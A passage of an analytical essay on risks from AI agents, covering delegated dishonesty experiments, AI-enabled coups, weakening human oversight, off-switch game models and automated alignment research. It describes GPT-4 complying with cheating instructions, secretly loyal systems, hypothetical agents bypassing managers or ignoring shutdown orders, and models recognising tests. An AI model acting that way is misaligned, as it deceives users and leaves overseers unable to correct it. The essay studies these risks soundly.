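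### Goals that leave the dishonesty to the agent

A principal may also want the benefits of dishonesty without having to ask for it. A sales manager who tells an agent to double sales by Friday has not told it to lie to customers, but she may be happy not to know how it meets the target.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take advantage of this. In the first study, 597 participants each saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, while one who always claimed a six would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

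| Who reported the rolls | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose the number it should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

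Honesty fell as the instructions became less explicit. Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that giving a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way. The results were similar when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". This counts against the possibility that participants who turned the dial towards profit had not realised they were asking for lies.

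In a second study, with 801 people, participants in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were about as dishonest as those in the first study. The first study assigned people to groups at random, so the way of delegating must have caused the differences between its groups. The second study alone could not rule out that dishonest people prefer to delegate. The stakes in the experiment were tiny, and no identifiable victim lost money. People might behave better or worse with a company's profits at stake.

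The researchers then replaced the dial with written instructions, as people use with language models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants asked people for it about as often as they asked machines. The larger difference was in what the agents did. Köbis and colleagues paid 975 people to act as agents and offered them a bonus for following their instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release on the study, gives these figures for instructions to cheat as much as possible:

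| Task | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Reporting taxable income | 26% | 61% |

In the tax task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. In both tasks, the same requests would produce more than twice as much full cheating from GPT-4 as from people, even though people gave up money by refusing. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so it was not due to how participants worded their instructions for machines.

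The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than telling the model bluntly, after the participant's instructions, that it was not permitted to misreport die rolls. Such a rule is easy to write for a die-roll game, but it is much harder to foresee every form of dishonesty that might help an agent double sales.

All the models in these experiments came out in 2023 or 2024, and current agents may refuse more often. The dial results do not depend on how good a language model is, because participants chose the setting before any machine acted on it. They suggest that a more capable agent could make the problem worse, since it needs fewer instructions and the principal has less to spell out.

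An agent that finds a dishonest way to double sales may or may not have good goals in the sense used here, depending on what its manager wanted. If she would be appalled, the agent either misunderstood her or did not care what she wanted, but if she would be pleased, it did what she wanted. She may also have avoided forming a clear view, in which case there may be no fact about what she wanted.

### When nobody is left to refuse

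The human agents in the die-roll study often refused to cheat for a few cents. Soldiers and officials have sometimes prevented the takeover of a country by refusing to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

A person who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many others to fight, administer and keep quiet. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove that need, and with it a protection against coups. If AI systems more capable than people take over those jobs and obey only the leader, the leader no longer needs anybody's support. They think a very small group, or even one person, could then carry out a coup, including in an established democracy.

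Replacing people with machines that obey could make a harmful plot much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of 200 officers, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 cooperate is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 29,000. If machines that never refuse replace all but ten of the officers, the chance rises to about 60%. The same formula gives an agent's chance of finishing a long task without a fatal error, except that here each possible failure is a refusal that would protect the public.

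Real officers watch each other rather than deciding independently, and a coup can succeed because everyone thinks it will. One refusal is also rarely enough to stop a plot. The protection is therefore weaker than odds of one in 29,000 would imply, but it still depends on the plotters needing people who might refuse.

Davidson and colleagues describe two other routes. The leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, and these systems could pass security tests and help with a coup once an army had deployed them. A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to build up their power. A secretly loyal system is hard to classify, because it does what its makers want while deceiving its official users. An openly obedient system is a clearer case of residual risk,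 because it doesn't seek power or hide anything but would help someone take over a country if that person told it to.

If AI systems refused to take part in coups, they might protect the public better than people do, since they would not fear the plotters or want a share of the power. But a million military AI systems running the same model would probably all refuse or all obey, so together they would provide only one safeguard. This is one reason Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, check systems for secret loyalties and share access to their most advanced systems with several parties.

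Their argument depends on AI that does not yet exist, and on governments putting it in charge of work that people now do. It would also matter which jobs AI took over, because an army that automated only its supply offices would still have soldiers who could refuse to fire.

### Does making AI obedient make it easier to misuse?

The coup scenario requires systems that reliably do what their leaders ask. Much alignment research aims to make AI do what people want, so it could make such a coup more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this problem for AI that is much better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such an AI might take power for itself if its goals are misaligned, or for a small group if its goals are aligned with theirs.

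They do not think that alignment must lead to misuse. It depends on whose goals the AI shares. If it served the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would be no one outside that group for it to exploit. It also matters whether the AI's goals keep up with changes in what people want. With "static" alignment, the goals match at one moment, so the AI could keep pursuing the old goals after people change their plans. With "dynamic" alignment, the goals continue to match, which makes the AI easier to correct but also lets a would-be dictator use it for a long plan that changes along the way.

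They argue that several common methods probably increase misuse risk in practice. Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless by rewarding the answers that people, or other models, prefer. Training in helpfulness makes a model much more useful to criminals, although training in harmlessness makes it refuse dangerous requests. Somebody with enough access can use the same training methods to remove the refusals, and small amounts of extra training have been enough to do this. Another method, representation engineering, alters a model's internal activity as it runs and can make the model either more honest or more dishonest.

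Corrigibility raises the same problem. A corrigible system lets people correct it, which is valuable if it has the wrong goals. But whoever gains the power to correct it can also give it worse goals.

In the first example of the motive-times-opportunity model, the risk was 2%. Suppose a new training method cuts *M* from 10% to 1%, which reduces the risk from misalignment to 0.2%, but also makes the system so obedient that the risk of a catastrophe from misuse rises from 1% to 3%. The sum of the two risks rises from 3% to 3.2%, even though the risk calculated with the model falls tenfold.

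Nobody knows whether the real numbers are close to these. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion "necessarily speculative" and acknowledge that they consider only a few techniques. They also point to work that may avoid the trade-off, such as making an AI's behaviour harder to change with manipulative inputs. Misalignment could also be catastrophic, so their argument doesn't justify leaving systems misaligned.

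### Is this only ordinary misuse?

People have always used tools and employees to do harm, and a chatbot with no latitude can write a fraudster's letters. A sceptic could therefore accept everything above and deny that it has much to do with autonomous agents. These cases count as residual risk, but that doesn't show that giving an agent more latitude adds to the risk. If it adds nothing, a deployer deciding how much latitude to allow can ignore these cases.

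The sceptic is right that some of the harm would have happened anyway. Intelligence services were breaking into networks long before they had AI agents, and Mitrokotsa thought that existing software could have saved the 2025 attackers a similar amount of effort. Latitude accounts only for the harm that people could not have done, or would not have bothered to do, without it.

The harm an attacker can do through prompt injection depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can only draft emails, the result is a bad draft, but if it can make payments, the attacker can steal money. People who set out to cause harm can also use agents that need little supervision in place of accomplices. If an operator has to spend five minutes on every two hours of an agent's work, one person can keep 24 such jobs going at once. Without agents, that person would need to recruit a team, pay its members and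 trust them not to go to the police.

Latitude also affects whether human approval is a useful safeguard. Requiring the principal to approve each payment could stop the thief with the false invoice, although a busy principal may miss a harmful step. Requiring approval would not have stopped the espionage campaign, because the attackers were the ones giving it, but it would have slowed them down and they might have needed more staff. Human approval protects the public from a malicious principal only if the approver is someone else who is free to refuse.

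### Would an agent with good values refuse?

Giving agents good values of their own might lead them to refuse harmful orders that merely obedient agents would carry out. How much this would help depends on what an agent can see and who controls it.

| Form of misuse | Would good values stop it? |
|---|---|
| The principal hides the purpose or splits up the work | Only if the agent sees enough to become suspicious |
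| An outsider plants instructions | Only if the agent notices that they are suspicious or harmful |
| The principal sets a goal and doesn't ask about the means | Usually, because the agent would look for honest means |
| A leader openly orders a coup | Yes, unless somebody has trained the refusal out of it |

Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour before the espionage campaign, so the operators had to deceive it before it would help. The training gave them extra work but did not stop them. A more suspicious agent would stop more attackers, but it would also refuse more honest people whose requests look the same.

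Good values should help most with vague goals and open-ended instructions, where the agent has the relevant facts. Commercial pressure may still discourage developers from building in such values, since customers want assistants that do as they are told. An agent that acts on its own moral views can also cause new kinds of harm. For example, a bookkeeping agent might give away a charity's money because it judges another cause to be better. Developers can limit this danger by building agents that may refuse a task but do not sabotage their principals or resist being switched off.

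Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a stronger version, in which a very capable AI has the goal of resisting misuse. They expect it would usually succeed, though perhaps not against an attack that exploits a weakness its designers had overlooked. But an AI that can prevent people from misusing it may also be able to prevent them from fixing it, and its mistakes about who is in the right would then be hard to correct. An AI that accepts correction avoids this problem, but it cannot protect the public from the people who correct it. For example, a conscientious objector that lets its developers retrain it will refuse an order to help with a coup, but may carry out the same order later if the plotters control its training in between.

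## How oversight weakens as latitude grows

An AI that accepts correction is safer only if somebody notices when it needs correcting. Human oversight can weaken even when no agent resists it, because giving an AI wide latitude leaves people with more to check, less practice at checking and more to lose by stopping the AI.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave a person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She also noted that if a machine decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can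 only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### More output than people can check

When an agent's output grows and the number of reviewers does not, a larger share of its errors escapes review. In a hypothetical company, reviewers can check 100 of an agent's outputs a day, and they catch 90% of the errors in the outputs they check. On average, 2% of outputs contain an error. If the agent produces 100 outputs a day, two contain errors, and the reviewers catch 1.8 of them and miss 0.2. If it produces 500, ten contain errors, but a random 100 outputs include only two of those. The reviewers still catch 1.8, so 8.2 errors escape, which is 41 times as many from five times the output.

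More generally, let the agent produce *N* outputs with an error rate of *e*, and let the reviewers check *K* of them and catch a share *c* of the errors they come across. When *N* is at least *K*, the number of errors that escape is

*e*(*N* − *cK*)

Once the reviewers are fully occupied, each additional 100 outputs adds two uncaught errors, compared with 0.2 for the first 100. The agent's error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05% for the total number of uncaught errors to be 0.2 at 500 outputs.

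The reviewers could also change how they work:

| How the company checks 500 outputs | Errors that escape |
|---|---|
| People check a random 100 | 8.2 |
| People check the riskiest 100, which contain 80% of the errors | 2.8 |
| An automatic checker catches 89% of all errors, then people check a random 100 | 0.9 |

Reviewing only the riskiest outputs works only if somebody can tell which they are. The figure for the automatic checker assumes that people still catch 90% of the errors it missed, which is optimistic if those errors are the hardest to see. The reviewers could also skim all 500 outputs, which would beat checking a random 100 if they caught more than 18% of the errors. So a company that checks a smaller share of its agents' work is not necessarily careless, but it needs to know how well its new method works.

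### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before somebody merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

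The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Much of the reviewing moved to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

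These percentages understate the change because there were about 310 pull requests afterwards for every 100 before. On that scale, the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number that received a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people did not review less overall. But the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approving roughly twice as many without comment as before.

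The limited outcome data favour reading this as a sensible decision to let software do routine reviews, rather than as a collapse in checking that has yet to harm the company. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed almost flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers also did not seem to approve AI-written work without scrutiny. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, it drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

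But a company can undo a bad change only after somebody notices it is bad, so weaker checking could keep the number of reversals low. A steady merge rate is even less reassuring, because it would also stay steady if reviewers approved everything. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but say their measures miss hidden defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets and many new code repositories.

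Data from other projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. The share of pull requests that got a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower when there were traces of AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people were responsible for much of the unreviewed work.

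*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests made by a person and an AI together closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, but that those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Pull requests may merge quickly simply because people give agents small, well-defined jobs.

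### Approving out of habit

Having a person check every action does not help much if the person has stopped reading. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely than one should and so missing its failures. It occurs mostly when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. In some of the experiments reviewed, people missed more failures when a system had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied, so a person can become worse at supervising an agent as the agent improves.

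Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. That rate doesn't establish that users had stopped reading the requests, because a perfect reviewer would have approved 99.9% of them if only one in 1,000 was dangerous.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate model that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

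The two sets of results also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have cut the share of missed commands from 11% to 10.4%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116.

Real users may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and so had nothing to lose from an accident. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing a product that removes most permission requests. But these factors probably do not explain the whole difference between 13.6% and 89%.

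Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. On this evidence, that was a reasonable way to give an agent more latitude and may have improved safety, although Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. People seem to pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones, though they may simply disagree with plans more often.

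Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

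Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is consistent with its own staff's sessions, in which the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, people should need to intervene less.

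Users may instead have become less vigilant. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Interruptions are also a poor measure of vigilance. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had what they needed. People who come back 750 times may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The study does not show whether users interrupted the turns that most needed it.

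Most actions taken through Anthropic's public programming interface are low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible when Claude classified them. But people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex, which are the hardest to follow.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge also warned that operators who only watch a machine will lose the skills they need when it fails. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and she thought they were relying on knowledge that their successors would never acquire. Operators get less practice at taking over when a machine is more reliable. She suggested that, ironically, the most successful automated systems may therefore need the most investment in training people.

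Programmers have begun to report something similar. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, 53 of whom were also interviewed. Some worried that they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. One said that it gets harder to take the time to learn something when producing output is so easy. Others had learned to do work they would once have avoided. For example, engineers who usually wrote server software were building user interfaces.

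These are people's impressions of their own skills, not measurements. The broader range of work may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who builds an interface with an agent's help can't necessarily tell whether it is secure. More than half of respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so most still got regular practice at checking, though that may not last as agents improve.

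### When stopping costs too much

A person may notice a problem and still decide not to stop the agent. Suppose that carrying on with a faulty agent would do harm *H*, and that stopping it would cost *C*. Stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the agent is faulty exceeds

*C* / *H*

Suppose a manager suspects that the agents ordering stock for her warehouses have corrupted the records. If she is right, letting them carry on would cost the company $10 million. While she still has clerks who can take over, stopping the agents costs $20,000, so she should do it if there is more than a 0.2% chance that she is right. A few years later the clerks have gone, and stopping the agents means closing the warehouses, which costs $2 million. She should then do it only if the chance is above 20%. It makes sense for her to tolerate a hundred times more risk than before, even though she is just as careful.

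Product design can make stopping an agent even more disruptive. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agent products, found that some business platforms let customers stop all their agents or withdraw the whole deployment, but not stop a single agent. Twelve of the 30 products either gave users no way to monitor usage or only told them when they had reached a limit. On a product with both limitations, a manager who noticed one agent behaving suspiciously would have little information about it and would have to stop every agent to stop that one.

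She can reduce the cost by retaining some staff who know the work, practising the handover and buying agents she can stop individually. These measures cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

### Competition against slow checkers

A careful company can struggle to continue when its rivals spend less on checking. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, possibly enough to make them uncompetitive.

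Competition can lead to too little checking when companies bear only part of the damage their errors cause. In the earlier example, a reviewer had to check about 56 outputs to catch one error. If each check costs $10, catching an error costs about $556. A company that loses $1,000 from every error will profit from checking, while one that loses $300 is right not to check, provided nobody else loses anything. But suppose an error does $1,000 of damage, of which the company bears $300 and its customers or the public bear the rest. Checking would then benefit society but lose the company money, and a rival that stopped checking could charge less. Making companies pay for the damage they cause would correct this, if someone could trace the damage to them.

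### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through many separate decisions to rely on AI, without any AI systems coordinating to seek power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents.

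The argument is that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to work, think, pay taxes and fight, so they have to keep enough people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Even cruel governments have depended on people in this way, and so do coup plotters.

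If AI does most of this work more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it and lose much of their influence. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive or content. People might try to use the law to protect their economic position, but the companies gaining from automation could use their wealth to influence the law and public opinion. People might stay rich but have little say over the economy or, in the worst case, become unable to afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

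One reply is that people who own things can have power without working. A retired shareholder has a say in how a company is run, and well-intentioned AI managers would follow her instructions. Kulveit and colleagues accept that investments, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people prosperous, but they doubt that people would keep their influence over economic decisions. The reply is also less comforting for people who own very little, since their share would depend on the continued goodwill of the state or of richer people.

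People might also notice what was happening and stop it, perhaps on the advice of their own AI systems. This would help, but each system serves its own principal. An agent could truthfully tell a company that replacing its staff would be bad for society if every company did it, but that refusing alone would put the company out of business. To keep its staff and stay in business, the company would need an agreement with its rivals or a law that bound them all. Governments have passed such laws before, including limits on child labour, but they did so when they still needed workers and voters.

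*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection to gradual scenarios, that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment could cause strikes, political upheaval or a collapse in demand, any of which might slow AI development and give people time to respond. Unemployment might also push governments to automate faster. Kulveit and colleagues describe how well-intentioned systems could leave people powerless, but they have not shown that societies would fail to react along the way.

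### Would a well-intentioned AI protect oversight?

An agent that shared its principals' goals might prevent much of this. It could slow down when reviewers fell behind, or point out the work that most needed their attention. Claude Code already shows some sign of this. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it, although Anthropic cautions that it may not have asked at the right moments.

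*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a mathematical reason for an AI to want human oversight. In its model, a robot is considering an action with value *U* to a person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain about *U*. It can act at once and bypass the person, which gives *U*; switch itself off, which gives 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

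Suppose a hospital's AI agent has a plan to rearrange the operating schedule. It assigns an 80% chance to the plan being worth 10 to the hospital and a 20% chance to it being worth −30. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it waits for a manager who knows which case is true and will allow the plan only if it is good, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Waiting is better by 6 because the agent learns from the manager's decision whether the plan is good.

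Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always makes the right choice, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, and it does better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes surer of what the person wants. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, and if there is any chance the person will choose wrongly, it does better to bypass her or switch itself off. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool probably should not let the toddler switch it off.

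The problem is that managers are not always right, and tired managers are right less often. Let the hospital's manager stop a share *d* of bad plans and approve a share *g* of good ones. The agent's gain from waiting instead of acting is then

6*d* − 8(1 − *g*)

The table uses the testers' results from Anthropic's experiment as catch rates for the less careful managers, and assumes that every manager except the perfect one approves 97% of good plans:

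| Manager | Bad plans she stops | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 6 |
| Careful | 90% | 5.16 |
| Approves mostly out of habit | 13.6% | 0.58 |
| Has already seen 50 requests | 5% | 0.06 |

If the delay reduces the hospital's benefit by even 0.1, an agent that cares only about that benefit will stop asking the manager who blocks 5% of bad plans. A well-intentioned agent therefore has the least reason to defer to people when their oversight has already weakened. A more far-sighted agent might keep asking because the hospital will need a competent manager later, or might send her fewer requests so that she reads them properly. The basic game leaves this out because it covers only a single decision.

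More uncertainty would restore some of the incentive, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will defer so often that it is not much use. A company that bought such an agent to save its managers' time would probably replace it with a more confident one.

Oversight also depends on what the manager can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, and finds that this gives the AI new reasons to disable its off switch. For example, the hospital's agent may want to delete some records that it knows are fully backed up. The manager doesn't know about the backup, so she would sensibly stop the deletion. The agent can then do better for her by going ahead without asking. It could tell her about the backup instead, but that works only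 if she has time to read the explanation and some way to check it. People usually see less of an agent's surroundings as its latitude grows, so such disagreements should become more common.

All these results assume that the agent allows for the relevant errors in its model of human wishes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined cases where this assumption fails. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI learns what a person values by interacting with them. Carey constructed scenarios in which an error in the AI's reward function, the formula it uses to value outcomes, removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

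In the hospital example, suppose the programmers left patients' travel distance out of the agent's model. The new schedule sends many frail people to a distant clinic, but the agent calculates that the plan is worth between 5 and 10 in every possible case. When the manager orders it to stop, the agent can only conclude that she has made a mistake, because nothing in its model could make the plan bad. It carries on for the hospital's sake. The earlier test of correcting an agent's false belief to see whether it changes course also fails here, because the order to stop is the correction and the agent cannot learn from it.

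*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system will shut down when it should under four demanding conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the person has observed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether deference that depends on uncertainty in this way is a feature or a bug. The toddler in the car is a good argument that it is a feature. But an agent with a faulty model can mistake even a sensible manager for the toddler, so agents cannot safely decide for themselves when to ignore the off switch.

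Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. Ideally, obedience would require only one small part of the system to work correctly, and engineers could verify that part without getting the whole model of human values right. Such a system would obey the hospital manager even if its programmers had forgotten about travel distances.

But it would not make her notice the problem. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the AI researcher Nate Soares and his colleagues originally wanted a corrigible agent not only to obey but also to tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. An agent can repair a broken button without asking anybody to change their plans. If the safety measure is a review team that can no longer keep up, the agent would have to produce less or persuade the company to hire more reviewers. It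 can warn the managers that errors are getting through, but if they understand the warning and still prefer the extra output, an agent that does what its principals want will keep producing it.

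## When AI systems that are not scheming do the safety research

AI developers have begun to use agents for safety research, including research into whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. This work is harder to review than ordinary software. A bug usually makes something fail eventually, but a wrong conclusion about an AI system's goals may look right until someone relies on it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that a developer could deploy a dangerous system while sincerely believing it to be safe. Their argument assumes that none of the agents doing the research is scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

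### The argument, step by step

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer with a research agent, Agent 0, that is not scheming. Many copies of it work with human researchers to study a more capable successor, Agent 1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps assess Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than people. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, so the older agent can still do the research needed to align the newer one.

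The plan could fail in five steps:

1. Agents do a growing share of the research behind each assessment.
2. Some of that research has no clear test of correctness, and people misjudge it in systematic ways.
3. The research therefore contains errors that neither the agents nor their reviewers notice.
4. The combined assessment makes the successor look safer than it is.
5. The developer trusts the assessment and deploys a misaligned successor.

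Most of the argument depends on the second step. Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks from the AI researcher Jan Leike. Experts can check and agree on the answers to crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, but not on the answers to fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. The trouble comes from fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, since almost anybody can tell, for example, whether a photograph contains a bus.

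Many questions in alignment research can't be tested directly because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the system they care about. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can usually measure the result they want more directly.

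### Wrong results, and correct results combined wrongly

In the first kind of failure, an individual result is wrong. Suppose an agent tests whether its successor schemes and saves the test in a file called "scheming_test.py". The successor sees the name and behaves well, so the agent accurately reports a perfect score but wrongly concludes that the successor is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think a human researcher would be unlikely to give the file such a revealing name.

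In the second kind, every result is correct but the researchers combine them badly. Suppose five studies each favour safety by four to one, meaning that each result is four times as likely if the successor is safe as if it is scheming. The developer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. If the studies are independent, the developer can multiply the odds:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1

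That leaves about a 0.1% chance that the successor is scheming. But suppose that all five studies assume the successor cannot recognise a test, and that a scheming successor able to pass one would pass them all. Then the last four studies add no evidence to the first. The odds stay at four to one against scheming, so the chance of scheming is 20%, about 200 times higher.

In a more realistic, intermediate case, a safe successor passes each test 80% of the time. A scheming successor has a 10% chance of recognising the tests, in which case it passes just as often. Otherwise it passes each one about 13% of the time. A safe successor is still four times as likely as a scheming one to pass any single test.

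| How the five results are related | Combined odds of safety | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| A 10% chance that the shared assumption is false | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| All five stand or fall together | 4 to 1 | 20% |

In the middle case, more tests of this kind could never raise the odds above ten to one. A developer who is willing to accept a 1% risk and treats the studies as independent would deploy the successor, which would be a mistake in the other two cases.

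Models' ability to recognise tests is already a practical problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test by the evaluator Apollo Research that gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. The model scored 99.6%, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it was in an alignment test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, many reassuring results could be misleading for the same reason.

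AI systems also help assess their successors. For its system card on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had two models, Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Claude Opus 4.7, probe the new model's behaviour in about 2,600 simulated investigations. Their findings generally agreed, but both are Anthropic models, so they may make the same errors. Mythos Preview also reviewed the written assessment and identified a gap that people had left, the lack of any evaluation that specifically tested whether the new model was gaming its training. Anthropic accepted the criticism.

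Researchers could avoid some of these mistakes by mapping which results depend on which assumptions, and safety engineers have methods for this. But they can only map the assumptions they know about. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are. For example, if you flip two coins, there are three facts to record: how each coin landed and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Checking papers in pairs would miss this kind of connection.

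A developer could also rely on a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to work out. But if an agent chooses the papers, the developer has to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect undetected errors to be a bigger problem when AI systems do the research.

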